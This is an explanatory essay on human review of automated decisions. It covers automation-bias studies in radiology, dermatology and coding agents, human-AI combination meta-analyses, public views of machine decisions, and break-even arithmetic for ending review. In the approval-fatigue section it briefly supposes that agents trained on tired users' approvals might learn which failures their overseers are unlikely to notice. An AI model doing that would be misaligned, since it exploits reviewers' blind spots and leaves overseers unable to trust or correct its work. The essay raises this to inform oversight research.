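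A reviewer can approve a wrong decision or overturn a right one. Her catch rate is the share of the machine's wrong decisions that she overrides, and her false override rate is the share of its right decisions that she overrides. The catch rate alone doesn't show whether she can tell wrong decisions from right ones, because a reviewer who overrode every decision would have a catch rate of 100%.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker applied it to human oversight in 2025. The theory distinguishes a reviewer's skill at spotting errors from her readiness to object. In the simplest version, she feels some suspicion about each claim. She is more suspicious of wrong claims on average, but some of them look fine and some right ones look odd. She overrides the software when her suspicion passes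 a threshold.

Her skill is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by wrong claims and by right ones, measured in standard deviations and written d′:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′. Suppose an officer has a d′ of 1.5, and better information later raises it to 2.5.

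| Officer's situation | Wrong payments caught, per 100 | Right payments overturned, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Under pressure to work fast | 31 | 2 |
| Ordinary conditions | 50 | 7 |
| After a warning about missed errors | 84 | 31 |
| Ordinary conditions, with better information | 84 | 7 |

In the first three rows, she is equally good at telling wrong payments from right ones. With the warning, she catches 34 more of the wrong payments but also overturns 24 more of the right ones. With better information, she also catches 34 more of the wrong payments, but overturns no more of the right ones. If we know only that a training course's graduates catch more errors, the course may just have made them more suspicious of everything.

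### Doctors who see a wrong suggestion

Radiology provides some of the clearest measurements, because researchers can choose scans whose correct reading they know. In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate them on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of scans that the radiologists rated correctly:

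| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. The size of the drop needs careful interpretation, because the first column includes any help from the correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the results don't directly apply to a real product. A system that was wrong on 12 of 40 scans would also be a poor one, although doctors who used it for longer might learn to distrust it.

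Experience offered more protection in a smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI, which on some scans marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. Without the AI, inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in only seven. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With so few readers, the very experienced group may just have contained some unusually steady doctors.

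Doctors also review written answers from language models. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. Each doctor first recorded an answer alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites them. The doctor judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

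The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Results differed greatly depending on whether an answer's citations looked convincing. The next table covers questions on which only the doctor or only CORA was right at first.

| Doctor's view of the citations | Rejected CORA's wrong answer | Rejected CORA's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 28 of 121 (23%) |
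| None supports it | 23 of 25 (92%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

When a citation seemed to support the answer, doctors rejected fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones, roughly as we would expect if the citation had raised their threshold for rejecting an answer. CORA was right more often when at least one citation supported its answer, so citations were useful evidence, but they also made its errors more persuasive. It is a little uncertain whether the citations led doctors to accept the answers or the reverse. Chanda and colleagues told the doctors to judge the citations separately from the answer, but a doctor who already believed the answer may have read its citations more generously.

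The figures also imply that CORA alone was right on about 87% of the 192 questions whose citations three doctors rated. The doctors improved a great deal with its help, but may still have done slightly worse than CORA alone.

### Programmers checking an AI agent

An agent's work is harder to review than a single suggestion because it arrives finished and often looks complete. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people who could program in Python, most at an intermediate level. Each completed six tasks with an agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning that the code was wrong but passed the check.

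The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and edit the file. They easily identified the errors the checks revealed, but found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did, so an office can't assume that staff who often use AI will be good at checking its work. The type of error mattered even more than skill, as the share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

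People who missed a defect were usually confident anyway, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Among participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other, most said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. But a person who gave a high rating had not necessarily checked more than someone who gave a lower one.

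On-screen activity was also a poor guide to whether participants would fix a defect. Those who fixed one spent about 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish the two groups, and eye movements did not do so reliably. A manager who judged reviewers by how busy they looked could easily reward the wrong ones.

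Participants also seem to have become less careful soon after seeing a failure. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true gap may be much smaller. But the pattern fits what people said in the researchers' earlier interviews. One interviewee had been misled by an AI that cited a nonexistent article, and said the failure "snapped me out of it".

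### Reviewers as a check on discrimination

The AI Act also relies on human oversight to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this idea in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, with 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. They first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan. Each professional then made 12 choices between two of these people, as if hiring or lending, and earned more if the person chosen had done more sums or repaid more.

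About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the two groups with AI which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no detectable difference, because the professionals followed both models about equally. Those who chose alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model, which also led to discrimination against Italians.

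Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because the professionals often ignored the AI even though following it would have earned most of them more money. When one applicant's grade was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They departed from the fair model partly to suit their own preferences about gender and nationality.

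The two descriptions are compatible. A machine's bias can affect outcomes even when reviewers don't always follow its advice, because a slight influence in one direction adds up over thousands of decisions. Reviewers may also override the machine out of their own prejudice, which makes the results less fair.

The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this conclusion for people who see an AI's grade while making a choice. It is weaker evidence about reviewers whose only job is to find unfair recommendations, because the professionals in the experiment were paid to pick good performers. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

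### People with machines compared with either alone

A reviewer may make better decisions with a machine's help than without it, yet worse ones than the machine would make alone, so testing whether she is useful requires both comparisons. For this reason, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and found 106 published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

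The differences below are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but worse than the better of the two working alone, whether person or AI, by 0.23. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

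Two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI, illustrate the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

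Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update that covers only generative AI. AI agents did most of the work, from the search to the statistics. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, so some extraction errors may remain, but the result closely matches their earlier one, which they reached by ordinary methods.

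Medical trials show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and others in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and others, doctors improved when they used AI for either a first or second opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

These averages treat all the mistakes in a task alike. A reviewer could make a system slightly less accurate overall and still be worth having if she stopped the few errors that would do the most damage. Most of the experiments weren't designed to test whether reviewers do this. They also provide little evidence about a human on the loop.

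### Approval fatigue and the decline of skill

Laboratory sessions are usually too short to show how months of reviewing affect a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than its user can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. After enough requests, the user stops paying attention to what she is approving, a problem the paper calls approval fatigue. Because the agent does the work, she also loses the expertise that would let her recognise a bad plan.

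Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well when they train it. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will reinforce such summaries and make careful review even harder. An agent might also learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to notice.

This position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reports no new experiment, and the evidence it cites is uneven. Research on reduced awareness in people who supervise automation goes back decades, and the Polish colonoscopy study is direct but imperfect evidence of lost skill. The evidence for approval fatigue among users of AI agents relies a good deal on users' own accounts. The paper also cites a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent. The feedback loop through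 training is a prediction.

People may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. One argument against this is that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that users can't learn to authorise actions well. Participants in the coding experiment fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They improved within a single session, so the result doesn't rule out a decline over a year.

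Asking for more approvals could make a system less safe if fatigue is as strong as Mitchell and colleagues think. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request. In the model, safety improves at first as the agent refers more actions to her, then gets worse, because by the time a dangerous one arrives she is approving almost anything. Under the best policy, the agent refers only some of its actions. The researchers used real scored data about agents' actions but no human reviewers, so the model shows how fatigue could defeat an approval rule but not at what point more referrals start to reduce safety in practice.

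### What improves review

The benefits office could hide the software's figure until the officer has entered her own. This keeps the software's figure from influencing hers and leaves a record of what she thought. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that forcing people to think before accepting an AI's answer can reduce overreliance, though Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike such designs.

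However, people who judge first don't always stand by their judgment. Chanda's doctors all answered before they saw CORA's answer, but when CORA wrongly contradicted 48 of their right answers, they gave up 17 of them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment with X-rays, people also gave a diagnosis before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. Judging first also takes time, and an officer who calculates every payment herself saves none by having software.

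More time probably helps, but its effect is hard to measure. In the coding experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect after they found it. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge, or concentrating on borderline marks.

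An office can also choose which cases to send for review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. The second system was presumably better at identifying its doubtful cases, so its reviewers would encounter errors more often and be less likely to get bored.

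Planting errors can test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays. The benefits office could add a few claims with known mistakes each week, and give an officer a break or more training if she missed them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the technique but warn that managers could use the results for surveillance, and that any measure becomes less useful once people work to satisfy it. For example, an officer might learn to spot the planted mistakes but still miss real ones.

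It is less clear that planted errors make people more vigilant. In the coding experiment, participants caught 39% of silent defects before they first saw a visible failure and 40% afterwards. The catch rate was high immediately after a failure, but if this effect is real, it fades so quickly that errors would have to be planted often.

Independent information should help more, because it lets the reviewer tell whether the machine is right instead of just making her more or less suspicious. CORA's citations weren't fully independent, since the system that gave the answer also chose the sources. Many programmers who missed a silent defect had run generic checks instead of testing an example that would expose it. A benefits officer could phone the employer or compare the claim with tax records. None of these experiments measured how much such information improves review by itself. This is a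 serious gap, because California's new law on firing decisions depends on that improvement.

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations from the AI help reviewers. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected how well people performed with AI. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations, but this was a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways. *AI Consilium* mentions an experiment by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI made doctors less accurate, and visual explanations did not undo the harm. RSNA reports that after the mammography study, Thomas Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable. The study did not test these suggestions.

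A more promising approach is to give the person and the machine different parts of the job. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned subtasks in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to rely on. By 2026, there were enough experiments to find a significant association between dividing the work and better results, including when compared with the better of the two working alone. Nobody has yet shown that dividing the work caused the improvement.

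### Where reviewers are useful

The strongest evidence that reviewers help comes from tasks that people do better than the machine. In the birdwatching task, people and the machine together were 90% accurate, compared with 81% for people alone and 73% for the machine alone. Knowledge of the task also mattered in several other experiments. Advanced programmers caught more than three times as many silent defects as beginners, and the most experienced readers of brain scans weren't swayed by false alarms.

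Reviewers also do well when an error produces a visible sign. The same programmers who missed most silent defects readily dealt with errors that caused a check to fail. A benefits office could have a simple program compare the number of payslips in the file with the number counted. The officer would then see a warning on the cleaner's claim instead of having to notice the duplicate herself on her fortieth claim of the day.

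People may help more with open-ended work than with choices between fixed options. In the 2024 analysis, people and machines working together did worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks, by 0.27, and better on tasks such as writing or making images, by 0.19. The second figure could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. The possible gain on open-ended work is unlikely to help the benefits office, since approving or refusing a claim is a decision.

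An officer is therefore likely to help most with questions such as whether two adults live as a couple, if she has interviewed them and the software has only the form. She is likely to help least by checking the software's sums of typed figures, because it adds better than she does. She would find few errors there and might introduce some. If the office still wants her to take over when the software fails, it will have to let her keep calculating some claims without it.

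## How people regard decisions made by machines

If the cleaner learned that software had wrongly cut her benefit, she might feel wronged in a way she wouldn't if an officer had made the same mistake. Huq suspects that such feelings are mostly a matter of taste. Researchers can at least measure how common and strong they are by describing the same decision to different people and changing only whether a person or a machine made it.

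### The same bad result from a judge and an algorithm

People who lose a case tend to dislike the procedure, so a fair comparison of human and machine decisions has to keep the outcome the same. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) wrote stories about a man called John Smith, who always loses. He fails to get a refund for a camera, has to stay in jail until his trial, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Each participant read one version and rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

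The decision-maker was either a person or an algorithm, and the researchers described both as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not, and the decision-maker's reasoning was either easy to follow or too complex to describe simply. If the algorithm held the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. The second experiment used only the bail story.

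| Change in the story | Effect on rating, 2020 (1,710 people) | Effect on rating, 2021 (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning that is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing raised ratings of both the algorithm and the human judge, by amounts that did not clearly differ. Going by the 2021 figures, an algorithm's decision with a hearing and clear reasoning would seem about as fair as a judge's decision with neither. This comparison favors the algorithm, because a judge can also hold a hearing and reason clearly, and would then seem fairer than the algorithm.

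Chen and colleagues also estimated why people rated the algorithm lower. In the bail story, doubts about its accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that it understood John less well accounted for 12%, and the belief that he had less chance to make his case for only 2%. Most of the explained gap came from doubts about competence, even though the story said the algorithm was very accurate. These estimates depend on strong assumptions, because the researchers measured people's beliefs but did not vary them.

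### When people prefer the machine

Some experiments find the opposite. In six experiments by Chao and Choi (2026), more than 2,500 people imagined a dispute at work, such as a colleague taking credit for what they had done, with a bonus or promotion at stake. Participants thought a decision in their favour was fair whether a manager or AI made it. But they thought a decision against them was fairer if it came from AI, which they saw as less emotional and more impartial. This difference disappeared when the researchers reminded them that algorithms often replicate human biases.

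Other studies of employment have produced conflicting results. In three experiments described by CUHK Business School, nearly 700 people imagined that an AI system or a manager was deciding on their promotion or performance review, and they reacted worse to the AI. Professor Choi Sungwoo says this is because employees feel they are being treated as numbers. An earlier British study, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), has the same complaint in its title. By contrast, the University of Kansas's *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an online application exercise with nearly 250 people. Their views of its fairness did not seem to depend on whether an algorithm, a manager or a manager with an algorithm had accepted or rejected them.

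The kind of task may explain some of this disagreement. An analysis by Jackson Lu and others of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, found that people preferred AI only if they thought it more capable than a person and thought the task did not need a personal approach (MIT Sloan, 2025). They may be happy for AI to forecast stock prices but want a doctor to diagnose skin cancer, even if the AI is more accurate. A worker may likewise want an impersonal decision if she suspects her manager of favouritism, but may not if she thinks her work is hard to measure.

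### What an explanation adds

In Henning and Langenbach (2024), *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, 4,250 Germans read official letters about a daycare place, a university application and a refugee's request to move. In the daycare case, the council refused a mother a place for her child. Some participants saw only the refusal. Others also read either that the council had followed "the applicable regulations" or what the general criteria for giving out places were. The fullest letters added a reason specific to the mother, either that her chosen centres were full or that she could have had a place further away. Some letters had an official's signature, and the rest said the decision was fully automated.

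People rated the automated decisions as less fair than human ones, but giving individual reasons reduced the gap from at least 0.47 points on a seven-point scale to about 0.2. Reasons also affected the ratings more than who had decided. An automated letter that explained why the person had been unsuccessful scored an estimated 0.6 points higher than a signed letter with no reasons.

An individual explanation can also help someone find a mistake. If the cleaner's letter listed five payslips, she would notice the error because she had sent only four. But the phrase about applicable regulations, which gave people no information, also raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points. An office could therefore use such a phrase to make its decisions seem fairer without making them easier to challenge.

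Explanations also helped in hiring. In *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), a study with 921 participants, explanations improved people's views of the result, the process and their treatment, whether a person or an AI had turned them down.

### Whether a human reviewer closes the gap

In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) asked 1,800 Americans about a judge deciding bail or a sentence. On a five-point scale of procedural fairness, the judge scored 3.44 when relying on expertise alone, 3.35 when also consulting an AI tool, and 3.21 when relying on the tool completely. Combining expertise with the tool therefore avoided about 60% of the drop in fairness seen with complete reliance. Since all three versions included a judge, people seem to care what the judge does, not only that there is one.

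Fine and colleagues found that Black participants gave higher fairness ratings than white or Hispanic participants across the three versions taken together. They suggest that Black Americans may therefore be more open to AI in court. But the effect of using AI did not differ significantly by race, so the ratings may reflect participants' views of the judge more than their views of AI.

Hiring provides the clearest measure of how much people want a human to decide. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 American job seekers each chose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times. The researchers varied each feature independently to calculate how much it changed a system's chance of being chosen.

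| Feature | Change in chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens and a person then decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | +28.5 |
| A person reconsiders rejections | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
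| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent audit for bias | +6.8 |

These job seekers valued having a person decide about as much as sparing 20 of every 100 qualified applicants a wrongful rejection. That preference seems too strong to be only a matter of taste. Some participants may have assumed that a person would reduce errors further, although every description stated the error rate.

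People did not value appeals more when the system made more mistakes, although they should have if they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people may value a fair procedure partly for its own sake. They also note that applicants might doubt that appeals work in a system that makes so many errors.

Human review after an automated decision has had mixed effects. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites two studies by Zhou and others in which a manager's review of an AI rejection improved applicants' view of the organisation. But adding a human supervisor made no difference to perceived fairness in a loan experiment by Yurrita and others, which had 267 participants according to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). Wang and colleagues suggest that their result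 differs partly because their descriptions specified who decides rather than who supervises.

Review did not reassure benefits claimants either. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in Britain and the United States for *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. In the British study, 1,462 people considered who should decide claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. When AI was as fast and accurate as public servants, the average answer was 45.4 on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), a slight leaning towards humans. Telling some of them that claimants could ask for redress after an unfair rejection made no significant difference.

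Dong and colleagues found that people who claimed benefits were more reluctant to use AI than those who didn't, by nearly six points in both countries studied. People who didn't claim benefits overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, even when they were paid for accurate predictions. A council that asks the general public whether to automate benefits could therefore get a more favourable answer than claimants would give.

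### What real applicants do

Most of these participants were imagining a decision, and people with a job at stake may behave differently. In Jabarian and Henkel (2026), *Voice AI in Firms*, 70,000 people applied for real jobs and were interviewed by either a recruiter or an AI voice agent. Recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), and the AI interviews led to 12% more job offers. Nearly four in five applicants who were given a choice chose the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Convenience may have been one reason. The experiment shows that many people are willing to be interviewed by a machine, but it did not test whether they would accept being rejected by one.

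Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs to different kinds of interview. Compared with a group that had no interview, 53% fewer applicants continued when they had to record their answers with no person or machine responding, and 20% fewer continued when a person interviewed them live online. In a separate experiment with more than 600 people, participants saw the recorded interviews as less fair and expected more competition. Recruiters and a commercial AI tool each assessed the completed interviews. The 53% figure combines several formats of recorded interview, so it does not show how much of the drop, if any, was due to AI.

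Applicants may have feared the AI assessment more than they needed to. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as recruiters' scores at predicting applicants' success in the job market a year later. The AI also shortlisted more women than the recruiters did. Yet women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interviews, so some may have dropped out when the AI would have given them a better chance than a recruiter would.

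### Whether the preference will fade

Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review, expects fewer people to call for human decisions as machines improve, and thinks they may even start to call for machine decisions instead. He notes that some companies already attract customers by removing people from the process. The car dealer Carvana, for example, advertises how easily customers can sell their cars through its app.

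The best way to test whether attitudes are changing would be to ask similar people the same questions every few years. The studies of courts and public services can't show this, because they were done in different countries and used different stories and scales. People weren't uniformly hostile to automated decisions to begin with. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites an earlier experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than experts' decisions in important judicial matters.

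Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed two decades of experiments on consumers' reactions to AI, with 76,142 participants. They found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They describe resistance as "rapidly evolving" and often a product of how researchers study it, which makes a permanent dislike of machines less likely. But consumers' views of AI products may be a poor guide to how defendants would feel about an AI judge.

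Better machines should at least weaken the doubts about accuracy that Chen and colleagues found. The hiring experiment gives less support to Coglianese. Having a person involved added 28.5 percentage points to a system's chance of being chosen when it wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, and 23.9 points when it wrongly rejected 30%. People did not want human involvement any less when the system was more accurate. However, none of the systems had an error rate below 10%, so we don't know whether people would still want a person involved if the system were nearly perfect.

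People could prefer a human decision-maker at equal accuracy and still choose a machine that made far fewer errors. In the same experiment, an AI that decided alone and wrongly rejected 10% was about as attractive as a system that included a human and wrongly rejected 30%. If the gap were larger, many applicants would probably choose the machine.

Familiarity might make people more willing to accept automated decisions, as the popularity of AI interviewers suggests. But benefits claimants, who have the most direct experience of the welfare system, were more reluctant than other people. They may have more to lose from an error, or may have learned to expect bad software. Coglianese's prediction therefore seems more plausible for booking an interview than for deciding whether someone gets the benefits she needs to pay her rent.

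### Feeling wronged and being wronged

Governments have good reason to care about these feelings even if the feelings are mistaken. People obey the law partly because they think it is fair, and some may not apply for benefits if they expect a machine to flag them for fraud. In the British benefits study, people who disliked a proposed AI system tended to say its use would reduce their trust in the government.

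But people can be wronged without feeling wronged. The cleaner might accept her $180 because she assumes that a computer can't be biased or count a payslip twice. Chao and Choi warn that the main risk in workplaces is that employees will passively accept AI decisions rather than rebel, since those who believe AI is impartial are less inclined to question or appeal its decisions. Their acceptance would not show that the decisions were right.

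People can also feel wronged when they haven't been. An applicant may resent an AI assessment even if it is more accurate and more favourable to her than a recruiter's. Her resentment gives the employer a reason to explain the process or offer her an interview with a person, but it doesn't prove that the assessment was unjust.

How far surveys can test an ethical objection depends on what the objection claims. Sparrow's argument that killer robots express contempt for their victims relies partly on convention, so public attitudes are evidence for or against it. Experiments can directly test the objection that people need a human being to feel heard, and Chen's results suggest that a hearing before a machine provides some of the benefit. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's objection that a machine cannot itself stand trial would hold even if every defendant were happy with the verdict.

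## How reliable a machine must be before human review can end

Suppose an officer checks all 10,000 of the benefits office's claims while the supplier keeps improving the software. Eventually the software will make so few errors that she introduces more than she corrects. When this happens depends on her accuracy as well as the software's.

### The break-even point

Let e be the share of claims the software gets wrong. Let d be the share of those errors that the officer notices and replaces with the right figure. Let f be the share of the software's right decisions that she overturns.

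Without the officer, the error rate is e. With her, the remaining errors are those she misses, e(1 − d), plus the right decisions she spoils, (1 − e)f. Review reduces errors only if

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f < e

This simplifies to (1 − e)f < ed, which means that she must spoil fewer decisions than she corrects. Solving for e gives

e > f / (d + f)

If, for example, the reviewer corrects half of the software's errors (d = 0.5) and wrongly overturns 2% of its right decisions (f = 0.02), the break-even point is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%.

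| Software's error rate | Errors without review | Errors she misses | Right decisions she spoils | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 190 | 440 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 196 | 296 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 |

The officer is equally skilled in every row. In the last row, she has only 100 errors to find and 9,900 right decisions to leave alone, so by overturning even a small share of the right decisions, she adds more errors than she removes.

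Telling her to be more suspicious can make this worse. The imaginary officer warned about missed errors caught 84% of wrong payments but overturned 31% of right ones, so her review would reduce errors only if the software got more than 27% of claims wrong. If better information let an officer catch the same 84% while overturning only 7% of right ones, her review would reduce errors whenever the software got more than about 8% of claims wrong.

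The calculation so far treats every mistake as equally bad. If a missed machine error does k times as much harm as a wrongful override, review reduces total harm when e > f / (kd + f). With k = 10, the break-even error rate falls from 3.8% to about 0.4%. At an error rate of 1%, review would still raise the number of mistakes from 100 to 248, but it would reduce total harm from 1,000 units to 698, counting each wrongful override as one unit.

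A ratio of ten to one might be right if the software sometimes stops a family's payments altogether, while the officer's mistakes are small and easy to reverse. It would be wrong if the officer was just as likely to cut a correct $290 payment to $180. Two offices with the same software and staff could reasonably end review at very different error rates because they disagree about how bad each mistake is.

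### Time, boredom and selective review

Review also costs money. At five minutes a claim and $36 an hour, each check costs $3, and the office spends $30,000 a year on checks. Suppose a missed error does $200 of harm and a wrongful override does $20, which keeps the ratio at ten to one. Counting the officer's time then raises the break-even error rate from 0.4% to 3.4%. At an error rate of 1%, her work would prevent about $6,000 of harm a year, so the office could help claimants more by spending the $30,000 on something else.

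The officer's skill won't stay the same either. People pay less attention when errors are rare, and a supplier is likely to fix the obvious faults first. Once the software stops counting payslips twice, many of the remaining errors may involve income from a job that the claimant never mentioned, which the officer can't see in the file. If d falls to 0.2 and f stays at 0.02, the break-even point rises from 3.8% to 9.1%. She may also object less often, which lowers f. If she approves everything, d and f are both zero, and the office is paying $30,000 for reviews that change no decisions. An office therefore has to measure its officers again after the software improves.

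The office can also have the officer check only the doubtful claims. Suppose the software gets 1% of claims wrong but is fairly good at identifying doubtful ones. It refers 1,000 claims to the officer, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. Their error rate is 6%, above the break-even point of 3.8%. She corrects 30 of the errors, misses the other 30, and spoils about 19 right decisions. With the 40 errors in the claims she never sees, that leaves 89 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if she checked nothing and 248 if she checked everything. The work takes about 83 hours a year, compared with 830 for checking everything.

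Referral works only if the software can identify the claims it is likely to get wrong. If it referred 1,000 claims at random, they would contain about ten errors. The officer would correct five and spoil about 20 right decisions, so the office's total errors would rise from 100 to about 115. Software can also assign high confidence to a wrong decision, and no referral system will catch those cases. The office still needs to check a random sample of the claims the software didn't refer, if only to find out how many errors they contain.

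### Rare disasters and errors that nobody counts

An average error rate is a poor guide to rare disasters. If software gets a fraction e of claims wrong, the chance that it gets n independent claims right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n reaches 3/e. To be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 3.8%, the office would need to check about 80 claims without finding a mistake. For 0.4%, it would need to check about 750, which is still manageable.

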